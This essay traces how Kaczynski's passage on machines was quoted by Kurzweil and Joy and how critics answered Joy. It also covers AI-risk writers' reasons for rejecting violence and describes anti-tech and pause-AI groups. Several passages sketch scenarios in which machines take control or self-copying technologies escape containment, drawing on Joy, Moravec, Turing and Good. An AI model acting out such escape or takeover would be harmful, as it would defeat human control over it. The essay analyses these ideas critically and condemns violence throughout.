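Two technologists who rejected Kaczynski's revolution brought his passage on machines to a much wider audience. Ray Kurzweil, whose hopes of immortality Kaczynski later mocked, printed three paragraphs of it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which predicts that computers will overtake human intelligence. The extract appears under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", and readers have to turn the page to learn who wrote it. An imaginary reader named Molly then complains that a confessed murderer makes a poor spokesperson. Kurzweil replies that he is glad Kaczynski is in prison, but that terrorism can work. He says people partly dismiss the terrorist as crazy, but also suspect that a man with such strong feelings may have a reasonable point.

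Withholding Kaczynski's name makes readers judge the argument before they judge its author. But the extract stops at paragraph 174, five paragraphs before he says it would be better to dump the whole system. Readers who agreed with the extract had therefore agreed to much less than Kaczynski asks of them in the manifesto.

### What Joy accepted and what he added

Bill Joy was one of those readers. He had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) recalls meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and getting part of the unpublished book from him. Kaczynski's passage troubled Joy more than anything else in it. He began handing the book to friends, letting them read the passage, and watching them discover who had written it.

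Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he thought calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not refute his argument, and he admitted, with difficulty, to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

Joy saw fairly modest merit in the passage. He read it as a warning about unintended consequences, and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which has bred resistant bacteria. He did not accept Kaczynski's much stronger claim that technology as a whole destroys freedom, and wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life".

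Joy found more support for the passage in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he thought governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Joy also consulted the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that people would merge with machines gradually and get used to it. Kaczynski had feared that people would get used to such changes.

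Joy himself added the danger of self-replication. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. Something that copied itself every hour would number more than a million after 20 hours. He worried that genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and large facilities to make, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so that a small group, or even one person, could cause destruction on the same scale.

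Joy feared that too many people would have the power to destroy, which is almost the opposite of what Kaczynski feared in paragraph 174, where a few people control machines that dominate everyone else. A government could guard against Joy's danger by watching everybody closely, but that would give an elite more of the control Kaczynski feared. In his essay, Joy presents Kaczynski both as someone who understood a danger and as an example of it, remarking that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

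Joy thought computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published in March 2000, called his essay a landmark but doubted that a world of robots would come in its readers' lifetimes, if ever. It even suggested that some law might prevent a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. Joy's forecast has held up far better than The Register's. But nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines he expected within 20 years. He was also only half right that dangerous technology would need no large facilities. Training the most powerful AI models takes enormous data centres, but copying a finished model takes very little equipment.

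### Relinquishment

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger before he made his own proposal. People could leave for other planets, but most would have to stay behind. Engineers could also build defences against each dangerous technology, such as the tiny machines imagined by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, which would protect living things as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that these machines might attack the living things they were meant to protect.

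He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties against biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. Inspectors would have to check that laboratories complied. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so.

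Joy recognised that his precedent was an easier case than the new technologies that concerned him. Governments had run the weapons programmes, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspections would intrude on trade secrets and privacy. The precedent is also weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly breached the treaty.

Joy differed from Kaczynski mainly in thinking that people could choose among technologies. He thought there was still time to change course, but that nobody was trying yet.

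### The replies of 2000

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought these technologies impossible. Kaczynski would give up all technology, and Kurzweil understood Joy to want to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out only particular designs. One guideline he supported would forbid machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another would require any self-copying machine to get its instructions from a secure central computer, so it could not multiply without permission.

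He argued that broader bans would fail because nanotechnology comes out of thousands of separate projects that make things smaller. In his view, a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it, and deprive sick people of treatments. He also argued that any country that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide".

Kurzweil then quoted Kaczynski without naming him until afterwards, as he had in his book. In the passage, which Kurzweil attributed to "one observer", Kaczynski used medicine to explain why nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil said Kaczynski was right about how entangled the benefits and dangers are, but wrong about which are greater.

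But Kurzweil's own proposal counts against the premise he borrowed, because if engineers can build useful nanotechnology while avoiding machines that copy themselves in the wild, they have kept a good part and discarded a bad one. Kurzweil was closer to Kaczynski on inevitability than Joy was, since he and Kaczynski both thought that anyone who held back would lose to competitors. Kurzweil concluded that people should go forward carefully, and Kaczynski that they should wreck the system. Joy was the only one of the three who thought people could stop where they chose, though he agreed that an arms race would be very hard to end once it had begun.

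Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, self-copying software that people had learned to contain. He estimated that the damage from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and answered that society would respond far more intensely to something lethal. That is probably true, but defences against computer viruses improved through many failures, and people might not survive the first failure to contain a self-copying weapon.

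The philosopher Max More was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" because six billion people would not go along with it, and said that enforcing it would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He had a point about enforcement, but relinquishment does not need six billion people to agree if only a few organisations can do the dangerous work, as is now true of training the largest AI models.

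John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked people's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that enthusiasts of the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists had expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours drastically slowed the technology. The same seemed to be happening to genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable only a year earlier. Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

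Brown and Duguid also described warnings such as Joy's as self-unfulfilling prophecies, which help to prevent what they predict by alarming people into action. They thought this had happened with Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outrun the food supply and H. G. Wells's prediction that technology would crush society. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accepted that self-replicating technologies posed a serious challenge but objected that prophets make the threats look huge and the solutions tiny.

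Their view of AI has aged badly. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would be no threat until it could do such things as enter a debate or take a class. AI can now do both. Their point about society is still sound, and Jedlička has since raised much the same objection to gradual disempowerment. But their nuclear example is less reassuring than they supposed, because it suggests that when society restrains a technology, it may choose the wrong one. Public opposition held back nuclear power stations, which could have replaced a lot of coal, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

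### Quoting him as a prophet

Since then, writers have quoted Kaczynski for at least three purposes: to show that he foresaw the present, to provoke an audience, and to refute him.

Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* credits the manifesto with "scarily accurate predictions of the modern world" and reports that some people in technology are rethinking his legacy. Singularity Weblog's *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* asks whether he foresaw a future in which machines surpass people. Both describe the killings plainly. Sagar calls the manifesto one of the most widely read political texts since *The Communist Manifesto*, and mentions its strong sales and thousands of favourable reviews on Amazon. But *Mein Kampf* and Mao's little red book surely had far more readers.

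Kaczynski's record of predicting AI is mixed. In the manifesto, he only asks readers to suppose that computer scientists will build machines better than people at everything. His admirers rarely quote *Anti-Tech Revolution*, where he wrongly doubted that anyone would pay for such machines. He deserves more credit for the idea that people would drift into dependence on machines, although Butler and Wiener had anticipated much of it.

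In *Dark Ecology*, an essay published in Orion in early 2013, the English writer and former environmental campaigner Paul Kingsnorth wrote of reading Kaczynski's collected works, "I'm worried that it may change my life." The essay is about scythes, conservation and the failure of the green movement, and has little to do with AI. The Wilson Quarterly's *Dark Green* notes that Kingsnorth did not condone violent revolution. He recommended withdrawing from the fray, doing physical work and letting part of the garden run wild. He compared this to the work of a monastery librarian who guards old books as empires rise and fall. Kaczynski would have thought this withdrawal useless, since he believed the system would sooner or later reach everyone.

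Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025) discusses AI as the latest stage of a civilisation he calls the Machine. His web page of praise for the book, *What People Say*, includes a line from *The Spectator* describing him as "a mix between Frodo Baggins and Ted Kaczynski". The magazine evidently meant this kindly, and someone thought it would help sell the book. In 2000, by contrast, Joy felt he needed a paragraph of apology before granting that Kaczynski had one good argument.

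### Quoting him to provoke

The two most famous people who have praised Kaczynski's ideas were not talking about AI. On 6 October 2021 Tucker Carlson told his Fox News audience that Kaczynski was a "bad person, but a smart analysis I think of the way systems work", according to Media Matters' *Tucker Carlson praises the Unabomber* (2021). A longer quotation in Uproxx shows that Carlson was interviewing Andrew Yang, who had just left the Democratic Party to found his own, and used Kaczynski to explain why large organisations end up mainly protecting themselves. This idea is close to Kaczynski's theory of self-propagating systems, but Carlson applied it to political parties, and it also appears in many books on bureaucracy.

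On 10 June 2023, the day Kaczynski died, someone on Twitter quoted the manifesto's opening line, which calls the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race. Elon Musk replied, "He might not be wrong". He was responding to that line, but people often treat his remark as if it concerned the manifesto's passage on machines, possibly because he had recently given dire warnings about AI, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, about a month later, so he can hardly have meant that industry should end.

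Spiked's *Everyone's as bonkers as the Unabomber now* (2023) mocked the contrast between Musk's remark and his cars and spaceships. It also attacked people on the right who admired Kaczynski's criticism of the left, because it considered that criticism a pedestrian borrowing from George Orwell and the historian Christopher Lasch. New Statesman (2023) gave the name "Unabomber right" to a set of American writers who share Kaczynski's contempt for leftists and despise labour rights and social democracy. These writers have taken up the manifesto's criticism of leftists, which is the part that has least to do with machines.

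People on the left have quoted him too. Current Affairs' *The Tragedy of the Unabomber* (2023) called his criticisms of runaway technology and environmental destruction incisive and his methods abhorrent. It argued that he turned to terrorism because he despised leftists and would not join a social movement, and that terrorism had no chance of solving the problems he saw. That may be part of the explanation, but he also thought that no reform could work, so he would have wanted little from most such movements.

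Carlson and Musk could enjoy the shock of agreeing with a murderer without saying which of Kaczynski's premises they accepted. Joy said exactly how much he accepted, so readers could dispute Joy's position.

### Quoting him to refute him

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the whole manifesto seriously enough to answer it in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He agreed with Kaczynski that technology forms a system with tendencies of its own, which he called the technium. But according to The Roots of Progress, which endorses his reply, Kelly rejected the first axiom of Kaczynski's argument, that technology robs people of freedom. In Kelly's view, people all over the world leave villages for cities because they expect more choices there.

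Kelly's observation is a good answer to anyone who thinks people secretly want to live as foragers, but a weaker one to Kaczynski, because a family that moves to a city gives up most of what he meant by freedom. People may also leave a village because so many others have left that its school and shops have closed. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski in turn quoted Kelly's belief that the universe is waiting for life and the technium to fill it, as an example of what he called technological utopianism.

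Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, replied to the manifesto's passage on AI when Kaczynski died in 2023. It summarised his scenarios accurately and said they would sound very familiar to anyone following the current debate. It compared him with Jeremy Rifkin, whose book *The End of Work* came out in the same year as the manifesto. Both had expected machines to take people's jobs, and 28 years later more people had jobs than ever.

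The record number of jobs is less damaging to Kaczynski than to Rifkin. The world's population has grown by more than two billion since 1995, so the record doesn't show much. Kaczynski also gave the system another 40 to 100 years to develop, and he predicted that human work would become unnecessary only if machines could do everything better.

Pessimists Archive made two better points. It granted that Kaczynski had identified real problems but argued that halting technology is almost never the solution. It noted that he worried about pollution but opposed technologies that could reduce it. It also argued that heavy regulation of AI might strengthen the small elite he feared. Regulation can have this effect because large companies can afford lawyers and inspections that would ruin small ones. Governments can partly avoid the problem by regulating only the largest models, which small companies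 can't afford to train.

### The charge that AI-risk writers share his premises

Pessimists Archive said that Kaczynski "amplifies" AI doomerism, a hostile name for the belief that AI may destroy or permanently disempower humanity. By itself, this is an argument from association. In November 2026 Sagar, a political theorist, made a more interesting version of the charge against the rationalist movement.

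The rationalist movement began largely among readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute that Kaczynski scoffed at. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, describes its members as people who try to correct common errors in human thinking and believe in following every chain of reasoning to its conclusion, however uncomfortable. Many of them think that superintelligent AI could soon kill everyone. Leslie considers the project admirable in many ways but warns that people who push too hard on rationality can end up in fantasy. Photographs in his article show some of the Zizians, a small breakaway group that investigators have connected with several killings.

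Sagar compares Kaczynski with Luigi Mangione, whom he describes as the killer of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. He writes that both men excelled at technical subjects, came to see human beings as badly adapted to modern technology, and thought violence an appropriate response. He grants that people with such talents are not fated to become murderers. But according to a caption in the article, something has gone badly wrong if a person's worldview is "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber".

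Two worldviews can share many premises and still differ greatly. Most AI-risk writers reject Kaczynski's premise that no industrial future would be acceptable. Many of them hope for a future with far more technology than today, including cures for most diseases, and oppose the race to build superintelligence because it could destroy that future. They also spend much of their time proposing safety research, laws and treaties, which would be pointless if reform were impossible, as Kaczynski claimed.

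The worry did not come from Kaczynski either. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said people should expect machines to take control at some stage and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*. Wiener had published his own warning the year before. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. He said it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. None of these men objected to industrial society as a whole. Even Pessimists Archive suggested that Kaczynski might have borrowed his comparison of people with domestic animals from Butler.

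Joy is a partial exception, because he said that Kaczynski's passage helped to alarm him. But even if every AI-risk writer had learned the argument from Kaczynski, it would be no less sound, because its soundness depends on the reasons given and not on who first gave them. Philosophers call the mistake of judging an argument by its origin the genetic fallacy. One reader of Pessimists Archive wrote that the ravings of the deranged were "negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI". Another distinguished between stopping all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, and pausing a few exceptionally dangerous kinds until safety research catches up, which is Joy's position.

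However, these replies do not address the most serious worry behind Sagar's charge. A person who believes humanity is about to die and trusts his own reasoning completely may come to think that almost any act that might help is justified. Skrbina conceded something like this in his interview with Hsu. Someone could reach that conclusion without sharing any of Kaczynski's views about freedom or wild nature.

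### Why AI-risk writers reject violence

Yudkowsky, who did the most to start the movement, addressed this danger in a 2008 essay called *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that evolution has given people brains that are good at finding noble reasons for selfish acts, and that men who seized power or killed rivals have usually believed they were doing it for the good of the tribe. A person who concludes that a murder would benefit everyone should therefore treat the conclusion as evidence that his thinking has gone wrong, and he should not kill even if he can find no error in the argument.

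Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Moloch, gave a different reason in *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014). He imagined a Catholic who kills Protestants because he is sure they deserve it. Some Protestants are equally sure about Catholics, so both sides kill each other until everyone is worse off, and eventually agree to stop. A rule against violence is useful only if people keep it even when they are certain they are right, because their opponents are certain too. The same argument applies to AI. Without such a rule, somebody who thinks delaying AI will cost millions of lives through disease could claim the same right to kill as somebody who thinks AI will end the world.

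Violence would also be unlikely to work. Kaczynski's bombs did not noticeably slow computer science or genetics. AI-risk writers generally believe that several companies in more than one country are racing to build the same thing, so if one laboratory were attacked, the others would continue. An attack would probably make them more secretive, and it would make politicians less willing to listen to people who share the attacker's fears. If only an agreement between governments can stop the race, as Yudkowsky believes, anything that makes such an agreement less likely increases the danger.

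Yudkowsky supports some uses of force by governments. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for a worldwide ban on training very large models and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike. He also wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Some critics wrongly treated this as a call for terrorism. A treaty's prohibitions are public in advance, and governments answer for how they enforce them, while Kaczynski chose his victims in secret and answered to nobody until the FBI caught him. But a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, so anyone who accepts that risk has to weigh lives against each other, as Kaczynski's case for an early collapse also requires. Yudkowsky would need to be very confident both that uncontrolled AI is deadly and that the threat of force would prevent it.

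People who promote AI may bear some responsibility for their opponents' despair. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the concern that people may grow desperate when they keep hearing that AI is bound to arrive and disrupt their lives. That seems plausible, because people who believe that no law or vote can affect the outcome have lost the main practical reason to prefer laws and votes to violence. Kurzweil told Joy that the technology was inevitable, and AI companies often tell the public the same. AI-risk writers who say that governments can still stop the race give people a reason to keep working through politics.

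### What the quotation gains and what it costs

Quoting Kaczynski brought Joy attention, but some of it went to the quotation instead of Joy's own argument. The Register complained that "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the one extract from the manifesto, when most of the essay was about self-replication. Readers who remembered only that a famous technologist agreed with the Unabomber missed most of Joy's argument.

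Kaczynski's publisher, Feral House, also quoted Joy in the front matter of *Technological Slavery* as a sign of Joy's "regard" for Kaczynski's writing. Joy had seen merit in "this single passage", but the publisher replaced those words with "[Kaczynski's writing]", so that he seemed to approve of all of it. The publisher left out the sentence in which Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and did not mark the omission.

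Quoting Kaczynski adds no evidence to an argument about AI, because he had no expertise in AI and did no research on it. A writer who cites Turing or Good can at least point out that they understood computers better than almost anyone alive at the time. Kaczynski's name may even weaken a good argument, because it lets opponents talk about him and ignore the reasons. Opponents can also go too far in using his name against an argument. When the Heartland Institute put up billboards linking Kaczynski to belief in global warming, its own supporters objected, and it took the billboards down within about a day.

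There are still good reasons to name him. A historian of the debate has to, since Kurzweil and Joy quoted him. A writer who borrows his version of the argument should also say where it came from, because readers who discover the source later may feel tricked. Withholding his name until the next page, as Kurzweil did, works as a test of prejudice, but probably only once, and many readers now recognise the passage.

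The people Kaczynski injured have more reason than anyone to resent the attention. In a footnote, Joy quotes one of them, Gelernter, who called printing the manifesto a tough decision for the newspapers because it meant giving in to terrorism but might stop the killing. Gelernter said he would have told them not to publish, and was glad they hadn't asked him, "I guess". Writers who quote a passage from the manifesto today aren't trying to prevent more deaths, as the newspapers were, and they can quote Wiener instead to warn about dependence on machines.

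## Organisations that carry on his anti-technology programme

A few small organisations want the revolution Kaczynski called for, which Joy and Kurzweil rejected even though they quoted his passage on machines. These organisations build openly on his writings and hope to end the whole industrial-technological system, apparently by legal means. Reporters and researchers have written far more about the French group Anti-Tech Resistance than about Wilderness Front or the Anti-Tech Collective.

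### Wilderness Front and the Anti-Tech Collective

Wilderness Front says it is preparing the way for a revolution that would restore human freedom and save wild nature. In public, it mostly posts quotations from Kaczynski and short arguments on social media, and asks for donations and volunteers. It describes itself as a strictly legal group that does not advocate, condone or support illegal action. Outsiders know little about who runs it or how many members it has.

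Wilderness Front credits Kaczynski with predicting three decades ago that people would give up their freedom to AI because it was practical, which is roughly his argument about drifting into dependence. The group tells its readers they must choose between comfort and freedom, and it associates all industrial technology with comfort. A ban on AI would hardly affect that choice, because people would still have cars, central heating and supermarkets.

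Opponents call it hypocritical to campaign against technology on Instagram. Wilderness Front replies that revolutionaries have always had to use the infrastructure of the system they wanted to abolish. The reply is fair, since people can use a technology and still wish it didn't exist.

The Anti-Tech Collective existed by 2022, when Brown wrote a thesis at Southern Illinois University Carbondale about the group and its relation to Kaczynski (*Radicals Online*, 2022). Few others have written about it, and it is unclear who founded it, how many people belong to it, what it says about violence, or whether it has a position on today's AI.

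### Anti-Tech Resistance

Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR) began in Rennes, Brittany, in 2022. According to Wikipedia's article *Anti-Tech Resistance*, much of the group's ideology comes from Kaczynski's *Anti-Tech Revolution* and *Technological Slavery*, and most of its members live in Europe. Of the article's 38 references, 27 link to the group's own website or social media, so the article is more reliable on ATR's beliefs than on its achievements.

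Low-tech Lab's directory entry *Anti-Tech Resistance* (ATR) lists the group's talks, film evenings, courses in the criticism of technology, and outings where people learn farming and other low-tech skills. ATR also disrupts events. In November 2024 it protested at European Cyber Week, a digital security and defence conference in Rennes. Wikipedia's article describes this as a blockade. In its own press release, *European Cyber Week* (2024), ATR claims only that it got one talk cancelled during the four-day event. In the same release, it accuses a "technocrat mafia" of research institutes, arms manufacturers and telephone companies of falsely promising that AI would make France safer and more independent.

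ATR's targets show how little it has in common with most critics of AI. In February 2025 it held a meeting in Paris against the AI Action Summit, a gathering of governments and companies. It then interrupted a rival meeting against the summit, which the philosopher Éric Sadin had organised, because he had invited the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom ATR considered a pro-AI technocrat. Hidalgo cancelled her talk. In April ATR disrupted ChangeNow, a summit on environmental solutions that it called fake. In November it joined a demonstration in London against digital identity cards.

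ATR's size is hard to judge. A sympathetic account, Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Lille : l'« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques*, says that a central committee sends "missionaries" to found a cell in each city. The writer met the one sent to Lille, a science teacher who wanted to stop the spread of AI. ATR evidently hopes to grow, but one organiser in Lille is not much evidence of a mass movement.

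### Why they treat AI as a symptom

ATR rejects reform for the reasons Kaczynski gave, and its website has an essay on self-propagating systems and why nobody can take back control of them. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the wider outlook of anti-tech extremists, who see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another and in which human beings are merely cogs. They consider some technologies more harmful than others, and AI has become a major target partly because it is a powerful symbol of the whole system.

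To explain which technologies could stay, Kaczynski distinguished in paragraph 208 of the manifesto between small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, and technology that depends on large organisations. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but the aqueducts decayed because nobody could organise their upkeep. A refrigerator also depends on large organisations, since a few local craftsmen could not make the parts. ATR makes much the same distinction. It wants to abolish the web of technologies that developed after the first industrial revolution and go back to the tools people had before.

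AI is an extreme case by this standard because it needs advanced chips, huge amounts of electricity, and mines and factories on several continents. If governments banned AI but left all that in place, companies and armies would still have the means to build it and the same reasons to want it. An opponent of technology who accepts this reasoning will think a campaign against AI alone is a waste of effort.

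The first half of the argument is right, but AI's dependence on so much industry also makes it much easier to restrain than a technology that any village smith could make. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they buy the machines that print the circuits from one Dutch firm, ASML. Governments have already restricted where ASML may sell those machines, and did not have to close any hospitals or steelworks to do it.

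### Neither left nor right

ATR says it belongs to neither the left nor the right, so that it can concentrate on the technological system. In October 2025 it published Kaczynski's essay *The System's Neatest Trick*, which gives another reason for avoiding left-wing causes. Kaczynski argues that industrial society runs best when people of every race and both sexes can do any job and get along with one another. Prejudice interferes with this, he says, so schools and the media teach people to oppose it. Young people who feel rebellious then take up the causes they have learned to care about and attack the system for falling short of its own values. In his view, they help the system run more smoothly while believing they are fighting it.

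Employers do gain by hiring the best person for a job. But the FBI spent years trying to discredit Martin Luther King, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was doing the system's work. And a cause is no less just if a company profits from it.

Many French activists distrust ATR because of this stance. Extinction Rebellion France has circulated a text that discusses the group under the heading of reactionary ecology and describes it as rejecting feminism, antiracism and LGBT causes. In December 2025 several collectives in Lille published an attack on ATR, which Pièces et main d'œuvre quotes at length, asking in the title whether the group was half far-right and half reactionary. The collectives argued that the problem is who directs complicated machines and who profits from them, not the machines themselves. They wanted to seize the machines, plan their use democratically and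 use automation to shorten the working week.

Pièces et main d'œuvre answers with a letter in which Kaczynski called it a serious mistake to complain about "capitalism", because that suggests industrial society would be fine under socialism. He thought socialism in Eastern Europe had done more damage to nature than any capitalism in the West. The Soviet Union ruined the Aral Sea by diverting its rivers to grow cotton. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks common ownership is enough to protect nature, but the Lille collectives also asked for democratic planning, which the Soviet Union never had.

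The charge of fascism seems exaggerated, though the worry behind it has some basis. A group can stay out of antiracist campaigns without wanting a racial state, and ICCT points out that Kaczynski wanted to overthrow the technological system and did not advocate white supremacism. However, the environmental news site Reporterre summed up what it had found inside ATR in an October 2025 headline as "survivalism, discipline and antifeminism". ICCT also finds that the far right has increasingly taken Kaczynski up, and a programme whose only test is hostility to technology gives its members no reason to turn away a racist who shares that hostility.

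### Peaceful means and a deadly aim

According to Wikipedia's article *Anti-Tech Resistance*, the group (ATR) is known only for legal activism. Blocking a conference or interrupting a meeting may break some law, but neither is violence. ATR also calls itself an "above-ground" movement, a term radical environmentalists use for groups that act openly and keep apart from people who break the law in secret. By using the term, ATR promises not to break the law in secret itself, but does not say that others shouldn't. Wilderness Front goes further in its statement by also refusing to condone illegal acts.

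Neither promise covers the collapse these groups are working towards. ATR expects a revolution to set off a cascading failure of industrial technology. Even by the most generous estimate, that failure would leave more than half of humanity without food. ATR's members might therefore help to cause more deaths than any war in history, even if they never hurt anyone directly.

### Groups that want AI paused

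The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants governments to agree to stop training the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe and the public can control them. Stop AI, a smaller group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

| | Aim | Means | View of technology | View of violence |
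|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness Front | End the technological system | Publishing and persuasion | Industrial technology must go | Disavows all illegal action |
| Anti-Tech Resistance | End the technological system | Courses, talks, protests, disrupting events | Keep only pre-industrial tools | Known only for legal activism |
| PauseAI | Pause the most powerful AI until it is safe | Lobbying and lawful protest | Keep it, including most AI | Rejects it |
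| Stop AI | Ban superintelligent AI for good | Sit-ins and blockades | Keep the rest | Rejects it |

Current and former members of a group do not always follow its official position. In November 2025, Stop AI parted ways with a co-founder who, according to the group, had renounced non-violence.

Members of PauseAI and ATR might hold similar placards at a protest outside an AI company, but they would disagree if somebody found a way to make AI reliably safe. PauseAI would then have little reason to continue its campaign. Kaczynski objected to dependence on machines whether or not they made mistakes, so ATR might think the discovery made things worse, because people would hand even more of their decisions to machines they could trust.

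PauseAI and Kaczynski's followers also have opposite interests in whether a pause succeeds. If governments stopped the most powerful AI for twenty years and kept the rest of modern technology, PauseAI would have what it wanted. But Kaczynski's followers, who hold that the system can't be reformed, would have to explain how it had given up its most profitable invention. They could say that the pause would eventually break down, as he said of other laws.

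Groups that want AI paused have many more potential supporters, though probably very few of them want to give up electricity. Slashdot quotes a Wall Street Journal report about young people in the Bay Area who are leaving their careers for think tanks, non-profits and protest groups opposed to AI. The report cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 70 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 55 per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

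The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns against treating such people as extremists and compares them with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The Luddites first asked for negotiation and regulation, and only some of them turned to machine-breaking after these had repeatedly failed. Both sides in Lille also claim the Luddites as forerunners. The collectives say the Luddites opposed only the use of machines to cut wages, while Pièces et main d'œuvre says they opposed machines that took away work. Both are partly right. In Nottinghamshire, Luddites often broke the frames of employers who underpaid and left neighbouring employers' frames alone, while in Yorkshire they attacked machines that replaced skilled cloth finishers. The Luddites in neither county wanted to end industry as a whole, so they were closer to PauseAI than to Kaczynski.

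### The quarrel with the primitivists

Anarcho-primitivists trace society's problems much further back than Kaczynski, who did not object to small-scale technology such as a village smith's. John Zerzan, the American writer best known for this view, blames farming and the domestication of animals. He also blames number, measured time, art and even language, because he thinks symbols come between people and direct experience.

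The two men became friends after Kaczynski's arrest and later fell out. They had much in common. In his letter to M.K., Kaczynski recalled that before he went to Harvard he used to dream of escaping civilisation to live somewhere wild. But he thought the primitivists had invented a paradise. In his prison essay *The Truth About Primitive Life*, he attacked their belief that foragers hardly worked, treated women as equals and lived in peace with one another.

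Kaczynski's best evidence concerned work. Primitivists often cited the anthropologist Richard Lee, who found that the !Kung of southern Africa spent only about 17 hours a week getting food. Kaczynski pointed out that Lee had also counted 6 hours for making and mending tools and 19 for housework, for a total of about 42 hours a week. This refutes the idea that foragers lived at leisure, but it doesn't show that they worked as much as people do now, because someone with a 40-hour job also has to cook and clean.

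Kaczynski collected cases about women and violence from anthropologists whom primitivists admired. Colin Turnbull, for example, had written warmly of the Mbuti of the Congo forest but reported that husbands beat their wives. Such cases refute a claim about all foragers but don't establish its opposite, and many anthropologists still describe some foraging peoples as unusually equal.

Kaczynski thought the primitivists had read the values of the modern left into the past. He also had his own reason to want foragers' lives to have been harder than the primitivists claimed. If foragers had got their food in a couple of easy hours a day, they would have lacked the effort that the power process requires, and by his theory they should have been miserable.

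Zerzan was more equivocal about violence than Wilderness Front is now. In *Whose Unabomber?* (1995) he objected that mail bombs could kill children or mail carriers, but he also called the people Kaczynski targeted "little Eichmanns", after the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Kaczynski's victims included Hugh Scrutton, who sold computers. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* traces violent opposition to technology through the three currents in its title, and Zerzan's readers overlap with the first two.

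### Disputes over his legacy

People who admire Kaczynski's analysis disagree about what to do with it. Reader Supported News' *The Unlikely New Generation of Unabomber Acolytes* reports that John Jacobi found no flaws in Kaczynski's logic when he first read him. Jacobi later decided that the plan for a revolution was naive. Pièces et main d'œuvre defends ATR against the left but mocks ATR's central committee and its claim to be the most radical group of the age. Pièces et main d'œuvre also calls Kaczynski's killings stupid and repugnant, and thinks no one can return to a pre-industrial world, because people will have to live among industry's waste forever.

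The Ted K Archive, the largest online collection of Kaczynski's writings, is run by people who reject his ideas. As it approached its second anniversary, it held 2,650 texts, 293 of them by Kaczynski, alongside accounts by his victims and survivors. Its editors call themselves "pro-tech anarchists" who find his life and influence interesting. They compare their work to a memorial archive for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which would record the harm to the victims, the attackers' grievances and ways to prevent another attack. They add critical essays and disclaimers to some of the texts.

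A lawyer for someone who claims to have inherited Kaczynski's copyright has threatened the editors and demanded that they take the site down. The editors say that Kaczynski often used the law to make readers pay for his work so that the money would help anti-tech organisations, which they do not want to fund. Kaczynski's followers would presumably defend using copyright law in the same way that Wilderness Front defends using Instagram.

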